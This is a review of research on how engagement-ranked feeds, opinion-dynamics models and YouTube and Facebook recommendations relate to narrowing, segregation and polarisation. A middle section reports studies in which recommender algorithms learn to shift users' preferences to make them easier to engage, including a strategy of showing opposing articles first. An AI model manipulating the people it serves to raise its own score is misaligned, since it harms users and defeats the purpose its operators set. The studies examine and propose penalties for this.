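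A platform could run a stronger test by reducing the reach of hostile posts from a random selection of accounts for several months, then checking what those accounts post next. This would still miss much of the effect if posters also copy one another. To capture that, the platform would have to change the ranking for entire communities at once, such as everyone in some randomly chosen cities, and compare their posts with those from elsewhere.

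## How the loop runs between one user and the ranking model

Even if nobody adapts their posts to the ranking, one user's feed can change a great deal. In the simplest case, the user's tastes stay fixed and the feed narrows as the platform learns what they react to. The posts may also change the user's tastes, which is called preference shift. The platform can't easily use its own records to tell the two cases apart, since in both the user reacts to more of what the feed shows.

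### How a feed narrows when tastes stay fixed

Suppose hostile posts make up 10% of a feed. The user reacts to 6% of hostile posts and 3% of other posts, and these rates never change. Out of 1,000 posts, the 100 hostile ones get 6 reactions and the other 900 get 27. Hostile posts got 6 of the 33 reactions, or 18%, so the platform gives them 18% of the next feed. It then repeats the calculation with the new reactions.

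| Round | Hostile share of feed | Reactions per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33 |
| 2 | 18% | 35 |
| 3 | 31% | 39 |
| 4 | 47% | 44 |
| 5 | 64% | 49 |

The ratio of hostile posts to other posts doubles each round because the user is twice as likely to react to a hostile one. After ten more rounds like these, almost every post would be hostile. The platform now gets about 50% more reactions than at the start, even though the user has not changed.

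The share of hostile posts climbs gradually because the platform counts total reactions instead of reactions per view. Hostile posts collect more reactions in round 3 than in round 2 partly because the platform has shown more of them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a related problem called exposure bias. Users can react only to posts they see, so a missing reaction may just mean that the post never appeared. A platform that divided reactions by views would find the rates of 6% and 3% in the first round. If it shared out the feed in proportion to those rates, hostile posts would jump to 67% and stay there. If it sorted posts by predicted reactions, they would go straight to the top. Dividing by views would therefore remove the gradual climb, but the feed would still narrow towards hostile posts.

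Random exploration is one of several things that can stop a feed from going this far. The platform shows some posts regardless of their scores, partly to learn what else the user might like. In the example, if a fifth of every feed were a random sample of posts, 10% of them hostile, the hostile share of the feed would level off at about 65%. If half the feed were random, it would level off at 25%.

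People also get bored of hostile posts. Suppose the user's reaction rate for these posts falls by one percentage point each time their share of the feed rises by ten points. When hostile posts fill 40% of the feed, the rate is down to 3%, the same as for everything else, so their share stops growing.

Even rare negative feedback can have a large effect. Under X's weights from August 2026, one tap on "not interested" cancels about 86 likes. If all the reactions in the example were likes, hostile posts would lose their advantage once the user tapped "not interested" on about one in 2,900 of them.

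A feed can run out of hostile posts. If a user reads 100 posts a day and only 20 new hostile ones suit them, hostile posts cannot exceed 20% of what they read without repeats. This limit rises if posters respond to the ranking by writing more hostile posts.

### When posts also change the user

To describe a preference shift, researchers need a rule for how people respond to what they read. De Pasquale and colleagues use a simple one:

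x(t+1) = (1 − α) · x(t) + α · r(t)

x(t) is the user's opinion at step t, and r(t) is the position of the content the platform recommends at that step, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far one recommendation moves the user's opinion. If α is 0.1, the new opinion is 0.9 times the old opinion plus 0.1 times the position of the recommended content.

The platform in this model shows content at position 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5, and content at position 0 to everyone else. If two users start at 0.55 and 0.45, with α at 0.1, they reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten steps, and 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty. They start with similar opinions but move towards opposite extremes because the platform keeps showing them content from opposite ends of the scale.

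The drift to an extreme depends on the assumptions that the content is always one-sided and that nothing pulls the user back. De Pasquale and colleagues relax the first by replacing a fraction of the recommendations with random ones. In 200 runs of a simulation with 100 users and 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. It takes a lot of random content to make much difference. If a fifth of recommendations are random, the average content shown to someone above 0.5 is 0.9, so their opinion settles at around 0.9.

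An earlier model relaxes the second assumption. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, give the user a prior belief that never goes away:

o(t+1) = a · o(0) + b · o(t) + c · p(t)

The user's opinion o(t) runs from −1 to 1, and o(0) is their prior belief. Each article takes a side, so p(t) is either +1 or −1. The weights a, b and c, which add up to 1, set how much the user relies on the prior belief, the current opinion and the new article. A user is more likely to click on articles that fit their opinion. The platform mostly recommends articles from whichever side has had the higher click rate so far, with a small share from the other side.

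In the long run, the user's average opinion settles at (a · o(0) + c · m) / (a + c), a weighted average of their starting opinion, o(0), and the average position of the recommended articles, m. If a is zero, the starting opinion has no effect and the average opinion settles at m, which is the extreme if the articles all take one side. If a is above zero, a user who started out moderate stops short of that extreme.

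The table applies the formula to one of the cases Rossi and colleagues simulated, a user who starts at 0.30 with weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15.

| Articles from the favoured side | Where the opinion settles | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.15 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 95% | 0.60 | 77% |

The platform gets the most clicks when the user's opinion ends up furthest from where it began. Rossi and colleagues found the same pattern more generally in simulations, where most users became more extreme and recommendations worked better on extreme users.

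The user's final opinion also depends on luck. If the first few clicks favour the negative side, the platform may keep recommending it, and the same person settles at −0.30 instead of 0.60. This helps to explain how a feed could change many individuals without polarising a population, since people may swap positions. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes a model in which recommendations strongly affect individual users but leave the overall distribution of opinions as it was, so a survey that compared only the totals before and after would miss the individual changes.

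Some control theorists now treat the feed as an engineering problem, like keeping an aircraft level. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models many connected users and a platform that is rewarded for showing people what they agree with and penalised for polarisation. Mariano and Frasca prove that if the penalties are too weak, the problem may have no best solution, or the best solution may let opinions grow more extreme without limit. Real opinions can't do that, so the result is best read as a warning about how to write the objective. Their companion paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), gives a method for designing feeds when the penalties are strong enough.

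### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that people engage with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, because people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. This omission is serious for a theory of polarisation because angry replies led X's system to show people more posts they disliked.

Adding anger to the model can reverse the drift. Suppose a user at 0.7 reacts most to opposing posts, so the platform shows them content at position 0. Under the update rule above, those posts pull the user back towards the middle. Anger drives this user to an extreme only if opposing posts repel them, making them more attached to their own side. The model's prediction therefore depends on what people react to and whether they move towards it or away from it, and neither can be worked out from the equations. In Levy's Facebook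 experiment, news from the other side softened people's feelings about the opposing party. This is evidence against repulsion, at least for news articles, though insults may have a different effect.

### Why a system might profit from changing its users

In the models so far, the platform shows people what they already like, which changes them as a side effect. A further worry is that changing people may raise engagement over months, so a system trained to maximise it would learn to make recommendations that change them, even if nobody intends this. Researchers in this area say an algorithm has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score.

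*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. This second route is called auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour alters the data it later receives. The audience can change because people's interests change or because less predictable people leave.

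An algorithm that looks only at the next click should not benefit from such changes, because the gains come later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this short-sightedness is a reliable protection. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

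They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. Many of the resulting programs cooperated. The selection among copies had rewarded long-term results, although each copy was still learning from short-term ones. A different learning method also failed the test in three of five runs, without selection among copies.

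Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated news site, where reading about a topic always raises interest in it and readers who dislike the top story visit less often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. They point out that the simulation guaranteed some change by design, but they found that the choice of training method can increase it, even when the goal stays the same. They also tried moving each copy of the model between different audiences so that it cannot benefit from changing any of them. This remedy worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

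Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that explicitly plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of actions. They say that such a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

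In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

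The system learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing and right-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, and the second quarter showing them mostly articles from the other side, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them their own side's articles, which they now clicked more often than before. The strategy had no effect on the centrist user, and the system did not use it on them.

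Some invented numbers show why planning ahead matters. Showing the left-wing user seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks (7 × 0.3 = 2.1). If this raises the chance of a click on later left-wing articles from 40% to 60%, showing fifteen of those articles gains three clicks (15 × 0.2), for a net gain of about one. With only five articles left, it would gain one click, for a net loss of about one. A system that considered only the next click would never show the right-wing articles.

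The simulation is weak evidence that platforms tamper with their users, because the researchers built in the opportunity to do so. A simple strategy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards to the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the system still learned to tamper every time they retrained it. The comparison also means that a company could forbid tampering without losing much reward, at least in this setting.

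Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and discourage the changes that recommenders cause in users' preferences. Their simulated users had preferences that could change, and users with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender against the preferences users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

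| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest of the three on the usual measure, engagement under users' current preferences. But its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the preferences users began with. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less. The penalty largely prevented these shifts. It reduced engagement by 30% compared with the long-term system, which a company would notice, but by only about 8% compared with the short-sighted one.

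Any choice of preferences as a baseline can be criticised. People change their minds for good reasons, and a feed that held them to last year's opinions would serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat the penalty as a cautious default. A recommender that moves people far from both baselines deserves investigation, even if the change turns out to be harmless.

### What deployed systems do

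These studies of incentives all used simulated people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The sources differ on how common reinforcement learning, the riskiest kind of system, is. Kasirzadeh and Evans say Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use it, while De Pasquale and colleagues describe it in 2026 as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed.

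X's published formula scores a post by adding up a user's predicted reactions to it, without counting how the post might change the user's later behaviour. But companies also test different versions of a feed and keep the ones that bring people back. This resembles population-based training with engineers doing the selecting, and it could favour a version that changes its users, without anyone noticing that this is why it did better. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that reading the formula is not enough to rule out such an effect.

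### YouTube and the radicalisation claim

Researchers have tested the loop between user and recommender most thoroughly on YouTube, which recommends videos on its homepage and beside the video that is playing. In the best-known accusation against YouTube, published in *The New York Times* in 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, that videos about jogging led to ultramarathons, and that the site might be among the century's most powerful radicalising instruments. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two claims made in arguments of this kind, that recommendations create filter bubbles and that they lead users down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme versions of what they already watch.

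An early large study seemed to support the rabbit hole hypothesis. According to Liu and colleagues, Ribeiro and co-authors collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and followed nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on moderately radical channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones, the most extreme group. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the moderately radical ones, but not directly to viewers of mainstream media. The study showed that people moved to more extreme channels but could not show that recommendations caused the move, because someone who is becoming more extreme will look for such channels anyway.

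Other researchers ran audits with automated accounts, often called sock puppets, that watch videos according to a fixed rule. One team ran 100,000 of them and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, although Liu and colleagues note that the increase in extremity along a chain of recommendations was small. Studies also disagree about the direction of any bias. A study of real users' accounts found that recommendations leaned to the centre-right whatever the user's politics, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 bots in six political groups, found that they leaned left.

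Differences in method may explain some of this. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that most of the studies didn't account for personalisation. Many simulated a viewer who clicks at random, and only two followed real users with a browser plug-in. Researchers can hardly observe a feedback loop when the recommendations don't depend on what the viewer has watched.

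Browsing records of real people suggested that YouTube's recommender was not what drew them to radical videos. The average user did not watch more of these videos over time or towards the end of a long session, and people who watched them tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube. Many reached the videos through links on other websites. In another study, viewers of extreme channels were mostly people who already subscribed to them. However, these records contain what people clicked but not what YouTube offered, so they cannot show what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

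### Bots with real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to make that comparison. They chose 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which covered October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. Only about 1% of the histories in the full sample were far-right, so a random selection would have included hardly any.

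For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations: one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar video, and one chose a random homepage video. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel.

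On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. There was also no noticeable rabbit hole effect, in which the recommended videos become more extreme as the bots keep watching.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right ones. They stayed on the homepage longer, especially for bots with a long far-right history. A user who wants to watch something else can therefore widen a narrowed YouTube feed fairly easily.

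That condition limits what the experiment can show about preference shifts. Bots have no opinions to change, and the comparison treats everything the real person watched as the person's own choice. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, that taste would be counted as the user's own, and YouTube would appear to moderate it. The result is also less favourable to YouTube than it seems, because someone who watches almost nothing but far-right news is so unusual that nearly any mixture of popular videos would be more moderate. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019, so Tufekci may have been right about the earlier system.

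### Experiments with slanted recommendations

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's minds. They built a copy of YouTube with real videos and recommendations, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each of the next four videos from four suggestions. Some participants saw two suggestions from each side, while others saw three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

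The slant changed what people watched. Liberals with slanted suggestions chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The slant had little effect on opinions, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They compared policy opinions among liberals, conservatives and two groups of moderates in each experiment, and ten of the twelve comparisons showed no detectable effect. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted suggestions moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. A change of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The slant had no consistent effect on affective polarisation either.

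The experiments were large enough to reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04, so a big immediate effect is unlikely. But the slanted suggestions only slightly changed what participants watched. With four choices each, a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points is a quarter to a half of one extra video per person. The suggestions also ignored participants' viewing histories and were compared with a balanced feed, which most people don't have.

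In the fourth experiment, 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more so. The increasing sequence had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant one. Moderates' opinions did differ depending on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative sequence, so the videos could persuade people and the experiment could detect it. When Liu and colleagues analysed the transcripts of real recommended videos, they also found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. There is therefore little support for the rabbit hole in either what YouTube recommends or how people respond to it.

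A small effect could still build up over many sessions. The researchers say they recruited nearly as many people as they could for such long sessions, so nobody may ever detect a shift of 0.01 per session in a controlled experiment. If nothing wore off, fifty such shifts would add up to 0.5, half the length of the scale. If a fifth of the accumulated change faded between sessions, as prior beliefs pulled people back, the total would never exceed 0.05.

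## How users separate into opposed groups

Users are segregated only when different groups see different things. If a platform showed everyone the same ten hostile posts, their feeds would be narrow but not segregated. A platform can segregate users by showing similar people similar posts and suggesting that they follow similar accounts. It can also push the groups further apart by ranking posts by the reactions of a very active minority with strong views.

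### Similar posts and similar accounts

When a platform has little data about a user, it predicts what they will like from the behaviour of similar users. Suppose Anna and Ben both like posts about cycling, but Anna has also liked one post criticising the government and Ben has liked one praising it. Many people with Anna's record also liked a video mocking the governing party's voters, so the platform shows it to her. People with Ben's record preferred a video mocking the opposition, so it shows him that instead. A single political like from each of them was enough for the platform to show them opposing videos, although neither had disclosed how they vote.

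Suggested accounts work in a similar way if the platform looks for connections in common. Suppose Anna follows 70 accounts from her own side and 30 from the other, and each of those accounts follows 10% of the people on its own side and 5% of the people on the other. On average, 8.5 of the accounts Anna follows will also follow any given stranger from her side (70 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.05), but only 6.5 will follow a stranger from the other side. A platform that suggests the strangers with the most connections will therefore mainly suggest people from her side. If she follows 20 of them, the averages become 10.5 and 7.5, and the next suggestions will lean further the same way. (These figures are invented.)

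*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence on link recommendation, the technical name for such suggestions. In a modelling study by Santos, Lelkes and Levin, suggesting links between very similar users produced networks that made opinions more polarised. The effects of suggestions can also outlast the ranking that produced them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people kept following accounts that the ranked feed had led them to.

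### How an active minority moves the ranking

Strong views can spread even when everyone sees the same ranking. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) uses a model to show how. Readers in the model want to learn about something uncertain, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each reader has a hunch, and each article gives an answer. The hunches and the answers each form a bell curve around the truth. Readers arrive one at a time, and the same four things happen each time.

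1. The reader clicks on one article. They can see which side it is on, but not how extreme it is. Most readers prefer their own side, and articles near the top get more clicks.
2. The reader decides whether to share the article. They share it only if it is close to their own view, and readers with extreme views share much more often. (Likes count as shares in this model.)
3. The platform updates the article's popularity. A click adds one point, and a share adds a further η points, where η is a weight the platform chooses.
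4. The platform sorts the articles by popularity, and the next reader sees the new order.

In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a reader is willing to share anything is:

chance = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the reader's distance from the middle in standard deviations. The chance is zero for a reader exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

An article therefore earns an average of 1 + η × (chance of a share) points per click. The table compares a moderate article that 5% of its readers share with an extreme one that 20% share (both percentages are invented).

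| Weight on a share (η) | Moderate article: points per click | Extreme article: points per click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 21 |

Once the extreme article has more points, it rises in the ranking and gets more clicks from everybody, including moderates who can't tell how extreme it is until they open it. Some of the new readers share it, which lifts it further.

In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on from 1.8 to 2.8 units on the model's opinion scale. Germano and colleagues call this gap polarisation, but it is closer to segregation, since it concerns what the two sides read and not what they think of each other. The average distance between the articles people read and the truth, which they call misinformation, grew from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, because readers with extreme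 views more often found something they wanted to share.

Some of this follows from the model's assumptions. The truth lies in the middle of the range of opinion, so extreme articles are always less accurate. Germano and colleagues accept that the results may change if the truth lies far from the line dividing the two sides. Every reader also clicks on exactly one article, so moderates who dislike the new ranking cannot leave without clicking.

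The effect of η on segregation depends on who shares. When Germano and colleagues made all readers equally willing to share, a higher η reduced segregation instead of increasing it. The gap between the sides narrowed from 1.8 to 1.3 and the distance from the truth fell from 2.4 to 1.7, because most readers are near the middle and their shares promoted moderate articles.

For politics, the evidence favours the idea that extreme readers share more than moderate ones. Germano and colleagues cite research by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic on more than 10 million American Facebook users, which found that people at the political extremes did a large part of the sharing of national and political news, but found no such pattern for sport or entertainment. They also cite Braghieri and co-authors, who found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares.

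The model can also give left-wing and right-wing readers separate rankings, in which a click or share from the other group counts for less or not at all. This personalisation raises engagement and widens the gap between the sides, but it hardly changes how far the articles they read are from the truth. Left-wing readers mostly swap right-wing articles for left-wing ones that are about as far from the truth, and right-wing readers do the reverse.

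Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each share, which would make a high η less profitable. Platforms would not have to ban sharing, and no official would have to decide which posts are false. But on subjects where moderates share as much as anyone else, the tax would discourage a ranking that helps people find accurate information. They suggest that the tax could apply only to certain topics, such as politics and health, though someone would have to decide which posts are political.

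### Did Facebook's 2018 change make users more extreme?

Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, so Germano and colleagues treat it as a rise in η. They looked for its effects by using opinion surveys to compare how much views changed over the same period among people the new ranking could reach and people it could not.

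In Italy, they used 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range, by answering "left" or "right", for example, instead of "centre-left" or "centre-right". Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. The difference appeared from the third month. Affective polarisation also rose more among the internet users, by about 0.12 SD according to the paper's table. (Its text says 0.9, which does not fit the table.)

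In the United States, the researchers compared Facebook users with users of other social media in six surveys between 2016 and 2019. The share calling themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative" was 19% before the change. It rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users, depending on which factors the researchers controlled for, and one of the four estimates was not statistically significant. The researchers could not measure affective polarisation with the American surveys.

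These are some of the few figures that link a change in ranking to the attitudes of a whole population, but they are hard to interpret. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers had to use internet use as a proxy for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The results held when the researchers left out January to March, but this does not remove the election's effects on answers in the following months. In either country, if moderates lost interest in Facebook or in online politics, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind. The 2018 change also made interactions with friends count for more than those with strangers, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the weight on shares.

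### Testing the model on people

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) replaced the assumptions about readers with measurements. The team, which includes Germano and Gómez, recruited Americans for a simple news site covering gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants stated their position on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. They then saw ten articles about one event, each labelled left, centre or right, and had to click on one. After seeing the article, they reported whether they would like or share it on social media.

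The first 432 participants saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it, so the top article was a little over twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. Compared with chance, people with extreme views picked articles matching their exact position about 1.5 times as often, and people in the centre did so about twice as often. Liking and sharing were most common at the extremes, at about 50% on the far left and 47% on the far right, compared with 30–40% among everyone else.

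That difference is much smaller than in Germano and colleagues' formula, where a reader exactly in the middle never shares. If each like or share adds 100 points, a reader with a 50% chance of sharing adds 51 points on average and one with a 35% chance adds 36, so the extreme reader counts about 1.4 times as much. The imbalance may be larger on real platforms, where a small minority writes most political posts. Saying you would share an article is also easier than sharing it in front of friends.

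Another 1,534 people used a version of the site that re-ranked the articles after each visitor. In one setting, everyone saw the same ranking and only clicks counted. In the other, each like or share added 100 points, and left, centre and right users each had a separate ranking based only on their own group's activity. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, from 1 at the top to 10 at the bottom.

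| Ranking | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles ranked highest under a shared ranking. When rankings were personalised, far-right articles rose from near the bottom to the top for right-wing readers. Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than under the shared ranking, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrists' choices did not detectably change. The gap between what the two sides read widened on every topic except gender policy.

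The experiment changed personalisation and the weight on shares together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation alone widened the gap between the sides more than the weight on shares alone did. It also made what people read at least as extreme, and more extreme on immigration and climate change. The two together had the largest effect. In Germano and colleagues' model, by contrast, personalisation separates the sides without making their reading more extreme. The difference probably arises because many participants held strong views and preferred articles that matched them. In a shared ranking, the clicks of strong opponents partly offset theirs, which doesn't happen in a personalised ranking.

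The number of participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each setting ran only three times per topic, and every click altered the ranking for the next person, so the significance tests were wrong to treat clicks in the same run as independent. The experiment also did not measure whether participants' opinions changed.

### When creators and friends respond too

In the examples so far, the articles stayed the same and the readers did not talk to each other. Schüepp and colleagues modelled a platform with 600 users, whose opinions can change, and 50 creators, who gradually adapt to their audiences. Each user is influenced by friends, recommended creators and their own original opinion. When the platform recommended the creators closest to each user's current opinion, users formed distinct clusters around creators, and the clusters sharpened over time.

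Friends counteract this because, in the model, the more a user's opinion depends on friends, the less it depends on recommendations, and friends often follow different creators. For a simplified case where users have no friends and creators never change, Schüepp and colleagues prove that each user stays with one creator and keeps moving closer to that creator's position.

The proposed remedy is a "socially aware" recommender, which aims for the average opinion of a user's network instead of the user's own. A setting called d controls how much of the network it includes. At d = 0 it includes only the user, at d = 1 it adds the people who directly influence them, at d = 2 it adds the people who influence those people, and so on. At d = 3 clustering fell sharply and satisfaction stayed high. At d = 6 the clusters largely dissolved, but users were much less satisfied.

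This model measures satisfaction only by how close the recommended content is to the user's opinion, so it leaves out people who enjoy an argument. The team also ran the recommender on the real friendships of 4,039 Facebook users, but with invented opinions. Users can also form clusters without splitting into two hostile sides, since dozens of small groups, each gathered around a favourite creator, may disagree about different things.

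### How segregated are real platforms?

The strongest measurements come from Facebook. Germano and colleagues cite González-Bailón and co-authors (2023), who analysed data on about 208 million American adults and found that Facebook's ranking increased ideological segregation. Braghieri and co-authors (2025) attributed 82% of the polarisation in news consumption on Facebook to what the feed showed people.

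D'Ignazi and colleagues summarise an earlier study, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic in 2015, as showing that users' own choices reduced their contact with opposing views more than the ranking did. The earlier and later results are easier to reconcile given that a feed also reflects users' choices. A user whose friends are all conservative will get a conservative feed in any order, so a large effect of the feed does not imply a large effect of the ranking. Facebook has also changed its ranking many times since 2015.

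Milli and colleagues' audit found the opposite on Twitter, where the ranked feed showed users more political tweets from opponents than the chronological feed did. A ranked feed can therefore be less segregated than a chronological one and still show users angrier posts.

Patterns differ on other platforms. According to D'Ignazi and colleagues, people on Reddit often interact across political lines, and early research on Bluesky did not find that users with extreme views dominated activity there. The model implies that giving weight to shares should do less harm on such platforms. Much of the Facebook research also predates the shift to short videos from strangers.

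### Is contact the problem?

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam argues that social media divide people by bringing them into contact with others far outside their local surroundings. The filter-bubble account instead blames isolation from opposing views. In Törnberg's account, this wider contact drives partisan sorting, in which differences that used to cut across party lines, such as religion, hobbies and taste in cars, come to line up with them.

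Cross-cutting differences keep conflict in check. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg explained that two people who vote for different parties may support the same football team or agree on some other issue, so they are sometimes on the same side. *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, a University of Amsterdam press release reprinted by India Education Diary, gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who has more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican.

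Törnberg's model can produce polarisation even though each interaction makes two people more alike. Suppose nearly everyone in a rural town hunts and nearly nobody in a distant city does. Whether people hunt is then closely tied to where they live, but only loosely to how they vote. Now suppose they all go online and take up the habits of people who share their politics. Republicans in the city become interested in hunting, Democrats in the town lose interest, and hunting comes to divide the parties.

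If this is right, low segregation does not show that social media isn't polarising. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Facebook, had written that evidence for filter bubbles was "thin at best" and that many studies did not find social media to be the main driver of polarisation. Törnberg told Hendrix that the second point does not follow from the first, because feeds could polarise people in some other way. He described users as "thrown into a conflict" with the other side. Milli and colleagues' audit fits that description, since Twitter's ranked feed contained more opponents and more hostility.

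Törnberg's argument rests on a simulation, however, and applies to digital media in general, since people also meet distant opponents in a chronological feed. Ranking would worsen polarisation only by selecting the most hostile encounters, which Törnberg believes it does. The American parties were also growing more distinct long before social media existed, so online contact can at most have sped up the sorting. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether supporters of the same party in different regions become more alike as more of them join social media, and whether neighbours from different parties become less alike.

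A field experiment by Bail and co-authors (2018) also challenges the idea that people need more contact with the other side. They paid American partisans to follow Twitter accounts with opposing views. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, Republicans became more polarised, while Democrats shifted in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

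*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this with Levy's Facebook experiment, in which contact with the other side came from news outlets and softened people's feelings towards it. The source of the contact may explain the difference. Bail and co-authors also measured a different outcome, how liberal or conservative people's opinions were. Contact with opponents could push opinions apart while softening feelings, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that simply adding opposing posts to a feed is an unreliable way to reduce polarisation.

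### Division without a personalised ranking

A filter bubble should disappear when the platform stops filtering. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this on a simulated platform with 500 users, each controlled by a language model. They gave every user a profile drawn from an American election survey, including age, religion, party and interests. At each step, a user could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's or follow a new account.

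The users soon split along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is the share of links between groups minus the share within them. It runs from −1, when people follow only their own group, to +1, when they follow only others. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows were within the same group. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

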